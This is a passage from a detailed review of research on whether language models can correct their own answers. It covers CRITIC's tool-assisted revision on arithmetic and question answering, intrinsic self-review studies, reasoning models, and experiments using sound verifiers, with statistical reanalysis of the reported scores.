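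The same experiments include something close to pure re-querying. When the model stopped with an answer, the software prompted it to keep exploring other routes, without asking for an assessment. One such prompt raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 19% to 27%, but Zeng and colleagues found that too many prompts eventually lowered accuracy.

Drafting an answer before searching, as CRITIC does, can also make a model less accurate. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected questions that each of four open models had answered wrongly from memory. They put the wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, then supplied passages containing the right answer. When the earlier reply was worded as a flat statement, Nvidia's Nemotron was 16.1 points less accurate than when it had the same passages and no earlier reply.

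When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, the four models together repeated the old error in 58.6% of the answers they committed to if the earlier reply had been worded with hedges, and in 81.8% if it had been worded confidently. CRITIC's drafts end with "So the answer is", which is a confident wording. The next line is a question about what the problem with the answer is, which should weaken the tendency to repeat it, but Pagadala and colleagues didn't test a prompt of this kind. The earlier replies in their experiment were also all wrong. When CRITIC's drafts on TriviaQA were right, the same tendency probably protected them from bad search results.

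In Pagadala and colleagues' tests with live searching, returning twenty results per search instead of five put the right document in the list 8.6 points more often but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). Alam and colleagues did find a gain from extra documents, but Search-R1 receives the documents themselves, while these agents saw a title and a short preview and had to decide what to open. They often left the decisive page unopened even when it was at the top of the list. When Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage straight into the prompt, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 than with an irrelevant passage, and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron. Nemotron would have gained more if it had stopped searching sooner. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage in its prompt but kept searching until its budget ran out and never gave an answer.

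## Arithmetic checked with a Python interpreter

In their 2023 arithmetic experiment, Gou and colleagues used a Python interpreter to check programs that the models had written in the PoT style. The interpreter is more dependable than a search engine, which often returned the wrong page on HotpotQA, because it runs whatever program it receives and returns exactly what that program computes.

The arithmetic experiments used three datasets. GSM8K problems take several steps. SVAMP problems are short and need only one or two operations, and they are reworded to catch models that rely on familiar phrasing. Each TabMWP problem comes with a table, and the solver has to find the right numbers in it.

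### Scores with and without the interpreter's output

These are the percentages of problems the two OpenAI models solved. In the column "Critique without output", the model critiqued and rewrote its program without seeing error messages or values.

| Model and dataset | PoT draft | Critique without output | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
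| gpt-3.5-turbo, TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 |

With CRITIC, gpt-3.5-turbo gained an average of 7.0 points over the three datasets, and two thirds of that came from TabMWP. The average gain was still 5.5 points when the model wasn't given the interpreter's output. On GSM8K the model gained 5.7 points with the output and 4.5 without it, and on TabMWP it gained 14 with it and 12 without. On HotpotQA, by contrast, where the tool was search, nearly all of the gain in exact match disappeared without the tool.

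The interpreter's output may not even have helped gpt-3.5-turbo on GSM8K. The scores of 78.2 and 77.0 correspond to 1,032 and 1,016 correct answers out of 1,319, a difference of 16. By the same reasoning as for HotpotQA, that difference reaches two standard deviations only if the two runs disagreed on 64 problems or fewer. They may well have disagreed on more, because CRITIC changed the outcome on 158 problems compared with the drafts, and the model sampled its revised programs at random in both runs.

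The interpreter's output made a clearer difference to text-davinci-003. This model's GSM8K score fell 1.8 points when it rewrote its programs without the output and rose 2.1 points when it had the output. The difference between the two conditions is 51 problems, too many to attribute to chance. Gou and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to correct programs becomes "limited and unstable" without execution feedback, and this comparison is their best evidence.

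The size of the gain with the interpreter's output is less certain, because the CRITIC paper gives two figures for it. The main results table gives a score of 72.2, a gain of 2.1 points, and a table in the appendix gives 71.2, a gain of 1.1 points. Since each gain matches its score, a single mistyped digit can't explain the difference. The appendix table also has a different score for gpt-3.5-turbo answering directly, 29.6 instead of 27.9, which suggests that the tables come from different runs or different versions of the paper. The higher figure means a net gain of 27 problems and the lower one a net gain of 14. Judging from the oracle scores, revision changed the outcome on about 170 problems, which gives the net gain a standard deviation of about 13. Chance could therefore easily produce a gain of 14, and a gain of 27 is borderline.

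On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points whether or not it saw the interpreter's output. Every SVAMP score in the paper ends in .0, .3 or .7, which suggests a test set of 300 problems. The loss is then about ten problems, and gpt-3.5-turbo's gain of 1.3 points is four. Either change could be due to chance. Still, a loss is unsurprising for a model that solves 84% of the problems at its first attempt, because its score rises only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than five times the share of right answers it spoils. The oracle scores imply a ratio of about three and a half.

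Gains on TabMWP were several times larger than on any other dataset. In the oracle setting, text-davinci-003 repaired 86% of its wrong programs and gpt-3.5-turbo 76%, against 41% for gpt-3.5-turbo on GSM8K. With repair rates this high, the problems themselves were probably not hard for the models. More likely, the drafts failed for some shallow reason, such as returning an answer in the wrong form, and the worked examples in the second prompt showed the model what was required. That would also explain why the interpreter's output contributed so little on TabMWP.

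Gou and colleagues say that larger models benefit more, and cite TabMWP, where CRITIC added 4.7, 9.4 and 16 points for LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The results on the other two datasets give this claim little support. The gains were 2.0, 1.7 and 3.0 points on GSM8K, and 0.3, −0.6 and 2.7 on SVAMP. Of the two OpenAI models, the one that was weaker on TabMWP gained more.

### What the no-tool condition left in place

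To make the prompt for the condition without interpreter output, Gou and colleagues deleted the lines giving the execution status and value. They don't describe changing the worked critiques, which quote that output. The examples include accepting 22,000 as reasonable because it is greater than zero, attributing a failure to a `NameError`, and rejecting −4 because it is negative. A model that imitates them has to write about a result it hasn't seen, so it will guess the result or calculate it without the interpreter. Invented outputs may be why text-davinci-003's revised answers on GSM8K were worse than its drafts in this condition. If so, part of the interpreter's apparent benefit comes from comparing it with a condition whose prompt makes no sense without the output.

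The interpreter may also have helped determine when to stop in this condition. The full method stops when the result repeats, so the software has to run every program. Gou and colleagues write that they removed "only" the interpreter information, which most naturally means the text shown to the model. They don't say in the paper or in the README of their released code whether the runs without output kept the stopping rule.

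Whether the no-tool runs kept the rule matters because the rule works like a small vote. Revised programs are random samples, and work on self-consistency had shown, without any critique, that agreement among samples is good evidence of a right answer in arithmetic. If the no-tool runs kept the rule, their 4.5-point gain came partly from executing programs, even though the model never saw a result.

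### The programs that changed

Gou and colleagues classified every wrong GSM8K program by hand and counted the outcomes. The totals match gpt-3.5-turbo's scores. Of the 1,319 drafts, 956 were right and 363 wrong. CRITIC fixed 117 of the wrong ones and broke 41 of the right ones. The new errors offset about a third of the repairs, leaving a net gain of 76 problems, or 5.8 percentage points (5.7 if calculated from the rounded scores).

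| What was wrong with the draft | Programs | Fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran, gave a believable but wrong value | 281 | 75 | 26.7% |
| Ran, gave an unreasonable value | 61 | 35 | 57.4% |
| Syntax error | 17 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Runtime error | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |

The first group, which Gou and colleagues call intrinsic reasoning errors, makes up 77% of the total. In these cases the model misread the question or left out a condition, then wrote a program that correctly carried out the wrong calculation. Running the program exposes this kind of mistake only when the result is absurd, like a negative number of pizza slices. In the flour problem from CRITIC's worked examples, the faulty program charges for 4.8 bags and gets $48, which looks plausible, but the right answer is $50 because shops sell whole bags.

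An unreasonable value does give the model useful information, and the fix rate for that group is twice as high, a difference too large to be chance. Crashes come with the most explicit feedback, a message that names the type of error and often the variable, but only 7 of the 21 programs that crashed ended up with the right answer. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. It might be low because a program that no longer crashes can still give a wrong answer.

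The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much rewriting ordinary-looking programs contributed. A correct program doesn't crash or return an impossible number, so the 41 programs that rewriting broke must all have looked ordinary beforehand. Rewriting the 82 drafts with a visible symptom therefore produced 42 repairs and no damage, while rewriting the other 1,237 produced 75 repairs and 41 breakages, a net gain of 34. On these figures, rewriting only the programs that crashed or gave an impossible value would have gained 3.2 points by reworking 82 programs instead of 1,319. A script can detect a crash, but recognizing an impossible value takes judgment, and a short written assessment looks well suited to that task.

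Without seeing the programs' output, gpt-3.5-turbo still had a net gain of 60 problems, compared with 76 when it saw the output. The gain should have fallen to about 34 if the repairs to programs with visible symptoms of failure had depended on seeing the output. Either the model repaired many of those programs without seeing that they had failed, or it did better on the others.

The hand count also checks the method of estimating fix and break rates from oracle scores. For gpt-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, that method gives a fix rate of 41% and a break rate of 8%, while the hand count gives 32% and 4%. The oracle run repaired about 150 programs and the ordinary run repaired 117. In the ordinary run, the model keeps rewriting after it has found the right answer and can lose that answer. The estimates for HotpotQA and the other question sets are probably somewhat too high in the same way, but the difference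 between repairs and damage, which determines the gain, doesn't depend on them.

### Four transcripts

The simplest example Gou and colleagues print is about an avocado tree. The question gives the number of fruits for each year of the tree's life, and defines the crop in year eight as 200 less than the crop in year ten. The draft program calculated year eight first, so Python reported that the variable for year ten was undefined. The model wrote in its critique that year eight should come after year ten, moved the line, and got the right total of 2,350. Gou and colleagues label this a syntax error, although Python treats an undefined name as a runtime error, so the division between syntax and runtime errors in their table is loose.

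The second problem took two rounds, and in both the critique was wrong or incomplete. Mark is choosing between two party venues. One charges 200 dollars plus 5 dollars per guest for food, and the other charges 25 dollars per guest with food included. The task is to find the number of guests, $g$, at which the venues cost the same. Solving $200 + 5g = 25g$ gives $g = 10$.

The draft program used an unknown `x` as if Python could solve equations, and it crashed with a `TypeError` about adding a number to text. The model wrote in its critique that `x` was undefined, but that can't be the cause, because an undefined variable raises a `NameError`, as in the avocado program. The message implies that `x` already held text, presumably left by other code. The model also wrote that the equation was wrong and that the two costs should be equal. Its new program ran, but it divided 200 by the sum of 25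 and 5 and returned 6.67 guests.

In the second round, the model copied out the program as far as the line with the division and marked that line as wrong because "we can't have a fraction of a person". The critique didn't mention that the food cost should be subtracted from 25 rather than added, but the rewritten program subtracted it anyway. The program also rounded the result up, which was the only change the critique called for. The rounding had no effect because 200 divided by 20 is exactly 10. Rounding up without correcting the addition would have given 7.

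Here the interpreter's output was a real clue that something was wrong, and the model noted it in the critique. But the critique described only a symptom, and the model fixed the error when it wrote the next program. The critique may have helped the model change the plus to a minus, for instance because the model had just copied out the two prices beside the wording of the question, but the change might equally have appeared in any second attempt.

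In the dance-class problem, the model approved a program that gave 55% and then wrote one that gave the correct answer, 60%. Gou and colleagues rightly list this as a failure of verification, but the problem still counts as correct in the method's score. Their published algorithm would have accepted the model's approval and returned 55%. The method reached 60% only because the arithmetic runs stopped when a result repeated, not when the model approved an answer.

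In the last case, a partly sound critique led to a wrong program. The problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. The draft program looped forever and timed out. In its critique, the model gave a muddled account of the loop but correctly noticed that the melting rate was per 15 minutes and needed converting. The new program converted it wrongly, calculated how many snowballs had melted, and then ignored the result. It divided 60 by 20 and gave an answer of 3 hours. Gou and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each pattern occurs. They do show that the model can write a correct program after a wrong critique, and can still write a wrong program after making a useful remark.

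### A new program in every round

All four worked examples in CRITIC's GSM8K prompt end with "Here's a better solution" and a complete new program, even the one whose original program is correct. In that example, the critique gives conciseness as a reason for the rewrite, but the new program has 14 lines of code, up from 9. A model that follows these examples will rewrite every program it checks, so each round is a fresh attempt at the problem regardless of the critique.

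If the model solved every problem a second time, with the same prompt and the same average accuracy, and kept the second answer, it would on average correct as many wrong answers as it made right ones wrong. CRITIC corrected 117 wrong answers and made 41 right ones wrong, so the later programs must have been better than the drafts, or the stopping rule must have helped to keep the better ones.

The improvement may come from the critique, or from having the first program in context during revision. Another possible reason is the style of the worked examples. The drafting examples are unexplained code, and two of the nine contain misspelled variable names that would make them crash. The new programs in the revision examples spell out smaller steps and have comments on most of them. In one, the comments set up and solve an equation for the number of goats on a farm before the code computes anything.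 In another, two sentences describe how to buy the flour. The revised programs therefore include written reasoning that the drafts lacked, and it was known well before CRITIC that writing out reasoning before an answer raises accuracy on GSM8K.

One way to separate these explanations would be to show the model its draft and the interpreter's output, then have it write a new program in the fuller style without writing an assessment first. A majority vote over several PoT programs would test the stopping rule. Gou and colleagues ran neither test on arithmetic problems. They compared CRITIC with direct answers, PoT drafts and a version that critiques without the interpreter's output, and they included published scores for Self-Refine. They compared CRITIC with self-consistency and rejection sampling only on factual questions.

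### Stronger models and better tests

GSM8K is now too easy to be a good test of which of two ways of revising answers works better for a leading model. GPT-4 with PoT got only about 37 problems wrong in the whole test set, based on Chen and colleagues' score, so even a large difference between the two methods would amount to a handful of problems.

Software engineering problems are harder, but running the code can return more than a value, because programmers write tests to check that a program does what it must. In *ExecCritic* (2026), Tao, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft Research split the work between one agent that writes tests and another that repairs the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the same repair agent resolved fewer bugs with tests from a test writer that lacked their special training than with no tests at all. The interpreter ran those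 tests correctly, but the tests were poor. The model's requirement in the party problem that the number of guests be whole was in effect a poor test too, because the wrong answer 7 would have passed it.

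## The same critique with no tool

When Gou and colleagues took away CRITIC's tools, accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. But they had written those prompts for use with a tool, and the worked examples still included the tool's results. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Their prompts never mention a tool, so the model can review its answer using only what it already knows.

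### Review, then answer again

The test uses three prompts. The model answers the question and is then told, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." Finally, it is told to improve the answer based on the problems it found. A second round repeats the last two steps, for five calls to the model in all.

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems, 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options each) and 100 from HotpotQA. GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 from each of the first two sets, to limit the cost. Both models ran at temperature 1, which means they drew each word at random according to its probability.

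| Model and dataset | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Up to two reviews, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

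The last column is an oracle setting, so the model reviewed only wrong answers. Every score there is higher than the first answer's score, but none of the scores in the previous two columns exceed it.

GPT-4 had a net loss of 13 correct answers out of 200 on GSM8K. It started with nine wrong answers, so the loss would exceed two standard deviations even if it repaired all nine and broke 22 others. GPT-3.5's loss on GSM8K could easily be chance, because it changed about 330 answers and ended up with 16 fewer right ones. Reviewing arithmetic answers did not help that model, but it may not have harmed it.

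A revision can be right even when the critique before it is wrong, as one of GPT-3.5's successful repairs shows. In the problem, a host invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The model first removed the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, counting the absences twice and getting $18. In its critique, it called the figure of 0.75 bags per guest its own mistake, although that figure comes from the question. It then counted the absences once and got the right answer, $24.

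The collapse on CommonSenseQA has a simpler cause. The wrong options there are usually somewhat plausible, so a model that has to find a problem with its answer can find one and switch to another option. When the answer key is used so that the model revises only wrong answers, the same switching raises accuracy. Picking at random among the remaining options each time the key rejected an answer would have corrected half of the model's errors in two rounds and scored 87.9%, not far below the model's actual 89.7%.

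Huang and colleagues also tried gentler wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, at temperature 0. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds when it was asked to report any serious problems in an answer that "could be either correct or incorrect". It fell only to 91.0%, a loss of one problem in 200, when the model was asked to verify the answer and explain. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 41.5% even with the wording that suited it best. None of the three wordings improved accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

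### Why earlier tests had shown gains

Reflexion and a similar method called RCI, two of the earlier successes, used the right answers to decide when to stop, as in the table's last column. The model therefore never had to recognise a right answer itself, which Huang and colleagues think it can't do reliably.

Other gains came from making more calls to the model. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Huang and colleagues reran the method with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set. Debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but did worse than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. One round of debate takes six responses and scored 83.2%, while voting with six scored 85.3%. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

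A weak first prompt can also make revision look good. In one test from the Self-Refine paper, the model has to write text that uses 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them were required, but the critique prompt asked which were missing. In Huang and colleagues' rerun with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. CRITIC's large gains on TabMWP may have the same cause.

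Huang and colleagues suggest that a good first prompt should already produce the model's best answer, so a further prompt can only lead the model away from it. This is hard to reconcile with the success of chain of thought, where extra text written by the model raises accuracy. Their more specific explanation, that models judge their own reasoning badly, is easier to test.

### How well a model judges its own answer

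In CRITIC's verification experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo judged its own HotpotQA drafts correctly 54.0% of the time when it gave only a verdict, and 76.5% of the time when it first wrote a critique using searches. The difference was smaller on the other datasets, at 10.5 points on AmbigNQ and 4.4 on TriviaQA.

The two conditions differed in more than search. For the bare verdict, the model saw ten worked examples and chose between "true" and "false" without any reasoning. Some of the 22.5 points may come from reasoning before the verdict, and Gou and colleagues didn't test a written critique without search here.

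The 54% also understates how well the model could tell better drafts from worse ones. The probability it gave to "true" tended to be higher for better drafts, with an AUROC of 0.713, but the model evidently called too many drafts true. The probabilities it had assigned to the words of the draft as it wrote them were about as informative, with an AUROC of up to 0.749. Both fell short of the 0.831 from counting agreement among twenty samples, so asking the model for its opinion without a search engine was a poor way to judge how reliable its answer was.

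In their toxicity experiment, Gou and colleagues removed the tool in a different way, by replacing its scores with the model's own. They took 1,000 harmless text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models, and had the model continue each one 25 times. In the version with the tool, the Perspective API scored every continuation, and the model rewrote it up to four times, stopping once the score fell below 10%. The critique followed a template, for example "The text has 39% toxicity of insult." For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 50% fell from 0.192 to 0.040 with the API, but rose to 0.223 when the model supplied the scores itself. For text-davinci-003, the share was 0.210 for the original text, 0.045 with the API and 0.227 with the model's own scores.

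Gou and colleagues used the API both to decide when to stop rewriting and to measure the result, which makes this close to an oracle setting. Any kind of rewriting that continued until the text passed the API's check would have lowered the figure, and they didn't compare their method with drawing new continuations until one passed. When the model scored its own text, it had the harder task of matching the API's scores without seeing them. The model wrote no assessment even when it had the API's score, so the experiment shows the value of the score but doesn't test the value of a written critique.

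The worst failure in the CRITIC paper is a result that Gou and colleagues copied from Madaan and colleagues' 2023 Self-Refine paper. OpenAI's Codex, writing programs in a style similar to PoT, solved 71.3% of GSM8K problems. With Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own program until it writes that the program is correct, it solved 26.7%. With an answer key as well, it solved 76.2%.

Codex repaired about 17% of its wrong programs and broke about 69% of its right ones, calculated by the method used earlier for CRITIC's oracle scores. With CRITIC, gpt-3.5-turbo broke 4.3% of its right programs. Gou and colleagues blame unreliable feedback about whether the program was correct, but mistaken verdicts alone seem unlikely to explain Codex's high break rate. Some rewritten programs may also have failed to run or returned the answer in the wrong form.

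### Neutral wording and easy checks

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that Huang and colleagues had used prompts that biased the models against their first answers. One of their examples asks where you can find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with that answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when the prompt asked only whether the response was the most appropriate answer.

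Their other complaint concerns temperature. If a model gives probability $\alpha$ to the verdict "my answer is right" at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it writes that verdict with probability

$$\frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T} + (1-\alpha)^{1/T}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the model rejects its answer three times in ten at temperature 1, and this rate falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero. The risk is greatest when the model gives its verdict before its reasons, as GPT-3.5 usually did. CRITIC's worked examples put the checks before the verdict. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 lost accuracy even at temperature 0 in Huang and colleagues' tests.

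With neutral wording and temperature 0, each of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested improved by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points across six datasets. With the "find problems" wording, three of the four lost between 5.8 and 11.7 points. The wording therefore accounts for most of the loss, but the gain with neutral wording is very small. GPT-3.5 gained 0.3 points on GSM8K, or four problems. In Huang and colleagues' voting test, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 gained 5.8 points from a vote over three answers, which takes the same number of calls.

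The two papers hardly disagree about GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.0%, while Huang and colleagues found that it fell from 91.5% to 91.0% with their mildest wording. Each change is a difference of one answer on 200 problems.

Liu and colleagues also report large gains for the Qwen2.5 models, but a weak first prompt seems to explain these too. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 74.5 to 88.6 on GSM8K, while the 3-billion one started at 85.2 and barely changed. The larger model should not start more than ten points behind the smaller one, so something other than arithmetic was probably wrong with its first answers.

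The evidence for self-correction is better on problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on SAT, in which the solver chooses true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. A second look raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

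On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost about a point, and Haiku changed 13.25% of its answers from right to wrong. For SAT, Stav and colleagues asked the model to look again and give a revised answer. They had it write a separate critique first only on BBEH and an exam of expert-level questions, so the largest gains came without a critique. The tasks differ too much to conclude that the critique did harm, but the model evidently didn't need one to check a formula.

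Planning problems are similar, because a plan can be checked one move at a time. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld, puzzles about restacking blocks, from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on these puzzles. Results like these rule out the general claim that models can't correct their reasoning without outside help.

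### Models trained to reason at length

The 2023 conclusion no longer holds as stated for models trained to write long chains of reasoning, because they can correct mistakes before they finish answering. A separate review after the answer still doesn't reliably help much, and on some tasks it has no effect.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in one of two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. The benchmark's "blind spot" is the proportion of accuracy lost when the error moves into the model's reply:

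$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models not specially trained to reason. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. After an error was planted in its reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, and 90% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 91% without it.

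Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer noticing a mistake, whereas transcripts from reasoning models are full of them. Training smaller models specifically to notice mistakes can also help. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut the share of wrong GSM8K answers that a Qwen2.5 model judged reliable from 41% to 11%.

Every item in these tests begins with an error, so the tests can measure how often models fix errors but not how often "Wait" might lead them to change right answers to wrong ones. Planted errors are also easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made themselves, presented as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. CRITIC presents the draft as text to examine, which should help with the blind spot, but judging by these figures, models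 would still miss most of their own errors.

Reasoning models seldom change an answer once they have reached it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked each place where a possible final answer appeared. More than 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures exclude corrections made before the first answer, which may include most of the useful ones.

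*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) is the broadest test of asking models trained to reason to review their answers again. It covers 29 open models, including several of this kind. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning corrected 130 wrong answers but changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy by 6.5 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 and made 31 wrong. On Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations, Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 points. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, two other models trained on R1's reasoning lost 0.2 and 1.8 points.

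Some of the gains may have come simply from giving the models more tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning. Phi hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing its first chain of reasoning in about half of the GSM8K problems. Several ordinary models also had implausibly low initial scores. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 21.7% on GSM8K in this study and 83.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests, so many of the first answers were probably cut off or misread. The study's author could recheck individual GSM8K records for only two models, Phi and one other.

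Results on open-ended tasks are no more encouraging. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that models improved somewhat after reflecting on a failed attempt, but repeated the same kind of failure in 85% of 567 further attempts. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

Google's Gemini Pro models were the strongest in Stav and colleagues' tests, and they improved slightly on every test. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100% on SAT and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the BBEH questions without answer options. On the expert-level exam, where an answer is hard to check without knowing the subject, the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent with a sample of 161 questions. After critiquing and revising each answer, the model had corrected 17 wrong answers and made 15 correct ones wrong.

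## Feedback from a checker that is always right

When CRITIC failed, it was often partly because Google returned the wrong page or the interpreter ran a faulty program without reporting an error. Some problems can be checked more reliably. A short program can calculate whether an expression equals 24, or follow a plan move by move, and it never accepts a wrong answer. Researchers call such a program a sound verifier. If the verifier also accepts every right answer, any remaining failures are due to the model.

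### Guessing, judging and criticising

A model that revises its own work guesses an answer, judges whether it is right, and writes a critique for its next attempt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested these steps separately in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They first had GPT-4 do all three, then had a program do the judging and write the critique, and finally had the program give only a verdict.

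The tests used 100 instances of each of four puzzles. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The other two were Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and conditions. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt contained all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. For the fresh guesses, it received the original prompt every time, until the verifier accepted an answer or the guesses ran out.

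| Percentage solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges and criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Verifier, reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifier, names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verifier, lists all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh guesses and the verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
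| 25 fresh guesses and the verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

GPT-4 did badly at graph colouring with self-critique because it rarely recognised a correct answer. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, so the loop usually continued past a correct answer and ended on a worse one. Its critiques also mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. On Blocksworld, it rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans, and self-critique raised its score by 15 points.

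Stechly and colleagues conclude that a model can do well without any critique if it makes many guesses and a sound verifier checks them. Their results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld support this. The verifier was essential, because taking a majority vote over 15 guesses instead scored about the same as a single answer on every puzzle.

Blocksworld is an exception that the general conclusion leaves out. GPT-4 solved 87 puzzles when the verifier named the first error, compared with 60 when it reported only that the plan was wrong and 68 with 15 fresh guesses. If GPT-4 faced the same 100 puzzles each time, both gaps are too large to be due to chance. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports a smaller gap in the same direction in an earlier Blocksworld experiment, with 43 of 50 puzzles solved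 when the verifier named the first error and 37 when it didn't.

The feedback on Blocksworld named the move that couldn't be made and the condition it violated. GPT-4 received the same kind of message about Mystery Blocksworld and did no better than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Since the two puzzles differ only in the names used in them, the detail probably helped only where GPT-4 already understood fairly well what the moves do.

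The verifier generated all the detailed feedback in these tests. No condition combined the verifier's verdict with a critique by GPT-4, which would have been the closest equivalent of CRITIC.

### Where guessing again stops working

GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 puzzles with a single answer. If it had a 5% chance on every puzzle and its guesses were independent, it would solve 54% with 15 guesses, but it solved 28%. For Mystery Blocksworld, the same calculation gives 46%, but GPT-4 solved 9%. The chance of success must therefore vary widely between puzzles, with many close to zero. Extra guesses mostly help with puzzles the model could nearly solve anyway, and on Mystery Blocksworld, ten more guesses led to only five more solved puzzles.

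The price of an attempt matters too. Suppose a fresh guess costs $g$ to write and check and succeeds with probability $p$, while an attempt guided by a critique costs $g + c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, reaching a right answer costs $g/p$ on average by guessing and $(g+c)/q$ with critiques. The critique pays for itself if

$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 + \frac{c}{g}.$$

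In the Game of 24, an attempt is one line of arithmetic, so a critique several times as long is worth writing only if it makes success several times more likely. If each attempt requires an hour of software tests, $c/g$ is close to zero and almost any improvement justifies writing a critique. An agent that has emailed a customer can't start over with a new attempt.

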